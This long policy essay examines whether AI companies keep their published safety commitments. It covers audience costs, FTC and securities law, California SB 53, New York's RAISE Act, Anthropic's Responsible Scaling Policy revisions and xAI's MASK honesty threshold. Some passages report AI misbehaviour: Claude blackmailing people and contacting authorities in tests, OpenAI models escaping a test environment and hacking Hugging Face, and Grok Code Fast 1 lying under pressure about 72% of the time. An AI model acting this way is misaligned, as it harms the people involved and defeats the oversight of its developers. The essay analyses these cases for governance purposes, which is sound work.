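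A safety commitment is a promise rather than a threat, but keeping one can be humiliating too. If everyone knows about test X, a company that holds back its new model may reveal to customers and investors that the model failed. The earlier example assumed that the company loses nothing from this. If it lost 40, it would do better to break its published promise, at an expected loss of 30, than to keep it, even if it could not revise the promise. A company that had made the same promise privately to a government could delay the model and let people assume that the model needed more work.

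### What publicity costs an AI company

Publishing a commitment has other costs, which a company may bear even if it never comes close to breaking its word.

Publishing a commitment may make its wording vaguer. A company that expects journalists and lawyers to examine every sentence has good reason to leave itself room, as OpenAI does with the phrase "sufficiently minimized." A confidential agreement between two technical teams could name the test, the passing score and the date. However, outsiders can't compare public commitments with confidential ones, and internal rules could easily be just as vague.

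Publicity can also lock a company into a test that is no longer useful. Reiter (2025) argues that states generally prefer flexible policies to tying their hands, because a rigid commitment could drag them into the wrong war. Similarly, an AI company could have to hold back a safe model because it failed a bad test. In practice, companies revise their frameworks, as Anthropic has done repeatedly, which seems to weaken this objection to publicity. The embarrassment of revising may still discourage a company from dropping any test, good or bad.

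Detailed public commitments can also reveal what a company's models can do and where its defenses are weak, as Anthropic's risk reports might if it published them without redactions. Even disclosures that help no attacker can hurt the company that makes them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in test scenarios and had sometimes tried to alert the authorities to users' wrongdoing, and it received much hostile press coverage. A competitor that ran the same tests and said nothing would have avoided that coverage. The American nuclear industry keeps its plants' safety ratings confidential partly so that operators will be candid.

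Public commitments also carry legal risk, because California's Senate Bill 53 makes each extra sentence in a published framework a possible liability. This is an advantage for promises a company has already made, but a company deciding what to promise next may choose to promise less. The separate legal compliance frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI may be partly an attempt to limit that legal risk.

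Most of these drawbacks come from publishing the text of a commitment or the results of tests. Disclosing that a confidential agreement exists, and with whom, would reveal much less.

### When the enforcer gains from the breach

According to *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), publicizing one state's violation of nuclear nonproliferation rules can also lead others to break them, either because they learn that violations are more common and have milder consequences than they thought, or because they now feel threatened. The United States therefore hid what it knew about some countries' weapons programs when it believed that it couldn't reverse them and that other countries would follow. AI companies might react the same way to news that a rival had ignored its framework and got away with it.

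But the same history is also a reason to worry about relying on a private enforcer. American officials chose which violations to disclose, and the paper warns that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in enforcement. An enforcer who works in secret can also leave a breach unpunished for worse reasons than protecting the rules.

The Soviet Union was a good enforcer of the Jupiter promise because it wanted the missiles gone. But the people who could enforce an AI company's private promises often stand to gain if the company breaks them. A customer with a contractual right to block a release may be eager to use the new model. Directors answer to shareholders who would profit from the release, many employees own shares, and officials may want the model for their own agencies.

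In the example, the company gains 100 from the release and loses 30 internally, so it would pay up to 70 for a waiver of its contract. A customer that wanted the model might grant the waiver for nothing. An insurer that would have to pay for any resulting disaster might refuse 70 if it expected the release to cost it more in claims. The strangers whom a chemical weapon would kill lose the most from a breach, but they are not parties to the contract and don't know it exists.

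A private commitment is most likely to bind when the enforcer would suffer from a breach and has the authority to prevent one. Internal safety bodies often lack that authority. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company that wanted to bind itself privately could give a veto to directors with no financial stake in the release, or make any waiver require the consent of several outside parties. Each additional party would also make a leak of the agreement more likely.

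## The case that penalties matter and publicity does not

Those who think only penalties matter expect a company to break or rewrite a safety promise, public or not, once it gets in the way of a profitable release. Preventing this usually takes a government or a court.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites evidence from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, and concludes that when promises conflict with shipping a model, "the commitments seem to give way." Gallagher repeats the argument that the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that cut their returns, so even a company that started out worried about safety would have to act like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argues that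 banks let supervisors in because the government makes them, and doubts that outside monitoring works without "the looming threat of draconian fines."

### When a promise enforces itself

Cheap talk, which anyone can make freely and break without penalty, can still be useful when both sides want the same thing. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, neither has a reason to lie about which side they will take. Cheap talk stops working when the speaker gains from being believed and then doing something else. A careless AI company would like a reputation for caution as much as a careful one would, so both will promise to hold back models that fail a given safety test, and listeners can't tell the companies apart by their promises.

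A promise can hold without a court if breaking it would destroy trust that is worth more than the breach. The economist Lester Telser called such arrangements self-enforcing agreements in 1980. Suppose that breaking the promise brings a one-time gain G, that a reputation for honesty is worth V in every later year, and that the company values money a year from now at a fraction d of money today. If a breach would end the trust for good, the company keeps its promise when

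G < dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV / (1 − d)

If V is 12 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 108. That is slightly more than the 100 the company would gain by releasing the failed model in the earlier example, so it holds the model back even without a fine or contract. But the company expects to lose the full 108 only if someone is certain to notice the breach. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the expected loss falls to 54 and the company releases the model.

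A race with a large prize makes the condition harder to meet. Trust is worth something next year only if the company is still competing and still needs it, so a company that expects to win or lose the race may see little value in keeping its good name. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that one company wins or that this one drops out. The fraction d then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the value of future trust falls from 108 to about 31. The prize also raises G, because a few months' lead might decide who wins.

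This argument is weaker for an ordinary release. Companies release several models a year, so breaking a promise usually gives a company only a short lead, and a company with more business customers has more trust to lose. V could therefore grow as fast as G. The condition looks most likely to fail when a company believes one particular model could decide the race, which is also when the promise would matter most.

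Anthropic's experience doesn't quite fit the idea that its promises were cheap talk. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if the company could have broken the policy without consequences, there would have been no pressure, since it could have admitted that a model had crossed the threshold and released it anyway. Revising the policy was apparently easier than breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead."

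### Promises to customers

A company that publishes a promise may create a legal duty even if no law required the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, meaning statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway's privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it already held. The FTC charged that the broken promise was deceptive and that the retroactive change was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from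 the rentals.

The FTC therefore treated revising a promise as a possible offense in itself. But Gateway's customers had already relied on the old policy when they handed over their data. An AI company that drops test X before releasing a new model has taken nothing comparable from its customers, so the same argument would be harder to make. The FTC might also struggle to show that the test affected people's decisions to buy, since most of the people at risk from a chemical weapon aren't customers.

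The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception offense, so the first penalty is often small. The agency usually obtains an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks the agency could be much more aggressive with AI companies.

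### Promises to investors

Investors can sue a company for fraud if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to them and they lose money when the truth comes out. Courts dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements too vague or too obviously promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on.

Two cases suggest that shareholders have a better chance of suing successfully over a company's specific public claims than over its aspirational ones. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned over violations of the company's published ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered the code aspirational and found that publishing it did not amount to a claim that everyone was following it. Shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy sued over its safety statements, which included specific accident rates,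 after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. A judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner agreed to a $265 million settlement.

"We take safety seriously" is therefore probably puffery, while "Every model we have released passed test X" is a factual claim that an investor could prove false. A promise about future models falls between the two, and a company can protect itself by describing the promise as a goal, as Anthropic does with its Roadmap.

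Anthropic took on more of this risk when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. People who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection for forecasts with suitable warnings doesn't cover initial public offerings. The listing also created a public share price, which makes investors' losses much easier to measure.

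The change may already have affected what Anthropic discloses, since the company revealed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It might have told the public at about the same time anyway, but the timing fits the view that companies are most forthcoming when silence could cost them money.

Securities law protects investors rather than the people a safety commitment is meant to protect. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its shares rose, shareholders would have no loss to recover. Their lawsuits become a threat mainly when a breach leads to a scandal or disaster that drives the share price down.

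### Warnings as evidence

On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

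A warning isn't a commitment, so this case differs in kind from Gateway's. The plaintiffs can use the warning as evidence that the companies knew about the danger and carried on. Their case is difficult because private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, and a threat to humanity is mostly a future harm. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could make executives less willing to voice their fears, since future plaintiffs could quote them.

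### California's Senate Bill 53

General laws against deception do not require a company to promise anything. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

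The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those involving an AI-assisted weapon or a model escaping control. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years.

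Other information goes only to the state. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these filings through a records request, though from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents.

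A company that breaks its own framework, fails to file a required document or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed it by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

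The law also protects some whistleblowers. If an employee's work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, the company can't punish or gag them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The new protections don't cover telling a journalist. If a covered employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

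If the gain of 100 in the earlier example is in millions of dollars, one penalty under SB 53 adds at most 1 to the cost of a breach. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a long breach might lead to several penalties, but fines alone would rarely stop a valuable release. An official finding of a breach could do more damage, because it would give customers, investors and legislators stronger evidence than an allegation. *Trust but Verify* also describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy, which makes the small fines less surprising.

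### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as "High" risk in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project claimed this classification triggered a further promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

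OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, but that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and was relying on proxies. It had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

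OpenAI's legal position is weaker than its reply suggests. SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but not for failing to follow a framework, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still violate the law. The Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that the framework did require the safeguards, and its unclear wording makes that harder.

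The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, ten months later, there was no sign of a public enforcement action over the release, so nobody outside the state government and OpenAI could tell whether the accusation had had any consequences for the company beyond bad press.

The law was even less useful after a more serious event in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the event fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general criticized the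 company for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI became the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, asking California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that the amendments align it with California's law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

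The final text from the New York State Senate copies much of SB 53, with a few stricter terms.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred |
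| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the state office that runs the law can also act over missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid fees |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Its own whistleblower rules | Yes | No |

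New York is also building an office to run the law and a team to enforce it. The state opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The office and team could matter more than the larger fine, because a company's expected penalty depends heavily on whether anyone investigates. An Illinois law also starts in 2027, and the European Union's code of practice places similar duties on its signatories.

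### Penalties that depend on publicity

All of these laws weaken the claim that publicity doesn't matter. The FTC can't accuse a company of deceiving consumers with a policy they never saw, and investors can't say they relied on a secret memo. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the framework it had to publish, but not for breaking a stricter rule it kept private. Outside contracts, most penalties for breaking a safety promise apply because the company made the promise in public.

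Publicity also makes violations easier to detect. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report only because both were on the company's website. If the framework had been an internal document, only an employee could have made the accusation.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses an account of accountability with three separate requirements. Someone must be able to observe the company's conduct, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Supporters of penalties are right that publication only partly meets the first requirement. But a fine is as ineffective as an unenforceable promise if nobody has grounds to impose it.

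Penalties can work without a public audience. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they are published, so a company could be penalized for lying in a confidential filing. A legislature could go further and require companies to file detailed safety commitments in secret, with fines for breaking them. The regulator's staff would then have to do all the checking, and the public couldn't tell whether they had done it.

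### How liability changes the wording

Supporters of penalties have a different problem, because companies write the promises the state enforces. Suppose one company publishes a rule that it will never release a model scoring above 20% on test X. Another promises only to consider the results of test X when judging whether the risks are acceptable. The second company can release almost anything without breaking its promise. Raising the fine from $1 million to $1 billion would make the first company more careful, but would also give it a much stronger reason to switch to the second company's wording.

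Gallagher thinks this has already happened at Anthropic. By Gallagher's account, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before SB 53 took effect, is much thinner than its voluntary policy and defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor checking Anthropic against that framework would probably find it compliant. OpenAI published its separate legal framework three months after the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also had European rules to cover, but the accusation had shown the risk of relying on a detailed voluntary policy for legal compliance.

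Splitting the documents may protect companies less than they hope. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also qualifies. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. A company that abandoned a safeguard but kept describing it on its website could be liable even if its legal framework never mentioned it. No court appears to have decided either point.

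A company can escape a commitment more easily by revising it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and New York's law has the same rule. Both laws therefore penalize breaking a commitment but make revising one almost no harder than before. In the earlier example, a company that stood to gain 100 already preferred open revision, at a cost of 60, to a breach. A heavier fine would only strengthen that preference.

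One response is to have someone other than the companies write the rules. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit board sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the present approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York takes a middle course by requiring frameworks to describe safeguards "in detail," and the effect will depend on how much detail the new office insists on. Legislators could also leave the content to companies but make it harder to revise, for example by requiring several months' notice before a weaker promise takes effect. A company with a failed model ready to sell would then have to wait out the notice period or break its published promise.

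## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they publish?

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a frontier safety framework, and has publicly revised it eight times since. Its record suggests that a published promise can push a company to do costly safety work, but also that a company will rewrite a promise that might force a long pause. Other companies have shorter records, but one released a model that missed a safety threshold the company had published eight days earlier.

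### The promise to pause

Anthropic built the 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

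In February 2026, Anthropic published a review of the policy that set out what it had hoped to achieve (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted the policy to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that each threshold would give companies and governments a common point at which to act. Anthropic already suspected that it couldn't manage the most demanding safeguards alone, but hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

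Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that a company that had publicly called a safeguard necessary was expected to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of not having it. He writes that a large voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. The embarrassment is an audience cost, though a milder one than most readers of the policy probably had in mind.

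The promise also had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy also allowed this if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers still believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause.

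### Softer rules in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had broken some of its rules. It reported on its policy updates page that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the company hadn't designed its tests to leave the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier.

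Outsiders could hardly have detected most of these lapses, so Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them. But it also relaxed the requirements it had failed to meet. Version 2.0 of the policy doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin. It replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also no longer required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic only had to test such a model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards.

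Anthropic says in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the three-month schedule had made teams favor frequent evaluations over better ones. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the schedule inconvenient would probably have given a similar reason.

Anthropic changed its policy twice more shortly before the policy first required expensive safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. On May 14 it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal the model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

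Anthropic argued that the insider change made little difference to the risk, because the main worry at this level was that many people would get dangerous help through a jailbreak, and very few employees could have stolen the weights. According to Karnofsky, staff had also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it should stop even technical employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Still, Anthropic met a security standard that it had lowered the week before, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the earlier one.

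### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that a published framework can bind an AI company. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy let it deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant threshold or the stricter safeguards were in place. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 was above the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer make a good case that the model was below it, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, the company still couldn't tell whether the risk had been high.

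Making the model hard to jailbreak took work from many parts of the company. Engineers had to keep the classifiers cheap to run and build them into the systems that serve customers. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decided which customers to exempt, and made sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, only some of them would have prioritized the safeguards, and the protection would have been weak. Researchers had also developed the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

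Karnofsky works for Anthropic and helped design the policy, so this account is hardly independent evidence, but it isn't especially flattering either. Karnofsky is unsure whether protecting against this one kind of misuse was worth the effort. The policy also led the security team to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes a model's weights harder to copy. Karnofsky worries that this took attention away from many duller improvements.

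One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, estimates that someone can still jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of effort, which is very little for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The critic admits to having spent only about five hours on the question. If the estimate is right, the policy did bind Anthropic, but it made the company do something burdensome without making the world much safer.

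Publicity seems to have contributed to the pressure. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that a goal was publicly declared and had leadership's support, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. When the company activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Since then, staff who want to weaken a safeguard have often heard from colleagues that they would have to explain the change in the next update. An internal rule could have had the same support from leadership, but it wouldn't have required an explanation to outsiders.

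### Version 3.0

The safety levels after ASL-3 were far more demanding. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the thresholds for them within two years, and most people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing AI development, or nearly pausing it, potentially for years. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

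Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise to pause when the company couldn't keep risks acceptable, leaving only some narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. It also made security against theft by governments a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

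Anthropic said it made the change because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that the risks were high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible." Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough that it could easily comply, which outsiders would have found much harder to spot than a rewrite of the policy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

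The old policy was also close to requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. This requirement would have applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet do this, but added that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

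Anthropic did keep a related promise. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it later published one for Opus 4.6.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

One critic, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, considers Anthropic's change to its policy a meaningful breach of promise, while accepting that the text always allowed revisions. The commenter recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Employees contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of AI, and told the commenter to hold the company to its thresholds. When the commenter predicted that Anthropic would loosen the ASL-4 security standard before having to meet it, the employees dismissed the prediction.

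Karnofsky replies that the policy always let Anthropic revise its commitments, and explicitly included the possibility that it would if competitors made no similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he has found binding commitments harder to get right than he expected, and says a bad one can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong things. He therefore thinks people should ask whether each revision is an improvement, rather than assume that a weaker commitment is a betrayal.

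Williams and Freund first disliked Anthropic's new policy, then warmed to it. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk. They prefer its decision to drop the promise and explain why. They still think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they never thought the company was likely to pause.

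Anthropic's defenders are right about the text of the promise. The company had always claimed the power to revise it, and did so before the promise required a pause. But the critics have a good case about what employees told people, because Anthropic gained from the impression that the promise was stronger than its text. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who took a job because of the promise to pause got a weaker commitment than they expected.

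The revision was also difficult for Anthropic. Karnofsky started pushing for it in February 2025 and describes a year of hard work, which is evidence against the suspicion that the company can change its policy whenever it likes. News coverage was blunt, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* led with the dropped pledge. These difficulties slowed the change but didn't prevent it.

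### Since the rewrite

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, lets the company share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff. It also made the threshold for automated AI research harder to meet. The threshold isn't met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

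Anthropic said it was trying to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proven hard to define. The August Risk Report described the company's models as of July 15, a week after the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

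On November 10, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. The old policy had a similar threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Karnofsky writes that crossing it would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to pursue its Roadmap goals on security, monitoring and alignment, and submit any heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review.

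Nobody can be sure that the old policy would have led to a pause, because the old and new definitions differ and Anthropic might have been slower to announce that it had crossed a line that required it to stop. But the company removed the promise before finding out. According to Zinner, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold when it announced this.

Anthropic's record on its newer and softer promises is decent. It published the August Risk Report on schedule. It moved the Roadmap deadline for a project on extreme security from May 15 to September 30 because it had shifted the staff to more ordinary security work. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the project's aims, though it had done little on physical security. It also retired a set of alignment goals and admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. Readers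 can follow these changes because Anthropic publishes updates and keeps the old goals online. However, the company still decides for itself what counts as success, and none of the changes seems to have harmed it much.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. No promise in the policy clearly required the pause, though since April the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Concern about the risks, or about the company's image, was apparently enough to bring about the pause without a commitment.

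### The 2023 White House commitments

Judging how well the industry keeps its promises requires evidence from more than one company. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, helping people recognize AI-generated content and publishing reports on what the companies' models can do.

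Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, because 11 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged a little over half.

The researchers scored only what companies had publicly disclosed, so a promise kept in secret scores zero. A company that locked its weights in a guarded facility and told nobody would score lower than one that published a careful description of much weaker security. Companies also have their best excuse for saying little when the subject is security, since details could help a thief. But a company can safely disclose that it has a program to detect insider threats, so the 11 zeros still suggest that most signatories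 made little effort to show they had kept this promise.

A company can score low without breaking a promise. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, and some signatories, such as Palantir, aren't known for building such models. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without making a promise, so a high score doesn't show that the promise had any effect. The study is better evidence of how much an outsider can check than of how companies behave.

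### Promises that are hard to break

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the wording of the promises instead. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

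Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development. These findings are compatible because a company can promise to stop if it cannot manage a risk "adequately" without specifying what result would count as inadequate.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. AI companies know less about their risks than aircraft manufacturers do, and a number that nobody can estimate properly may be worse than none. SaferAI also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. A vague framework also makes it very hard to catch a company breaking its word, whether the company is careful or careless.

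### xAI's honesty threshold

Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework on August 20. As a condition for deployment, the framework required xAI's models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by instructing it to promote a company whose product has a known fault. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its stated belief. This separates lying from being wrong, although this kind of test covers only a small part of what people mean by honesty.

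On August 28, eight days after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. The company reported that the model's dishonesty rate on MASK was about 72%. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern, because people would use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant.

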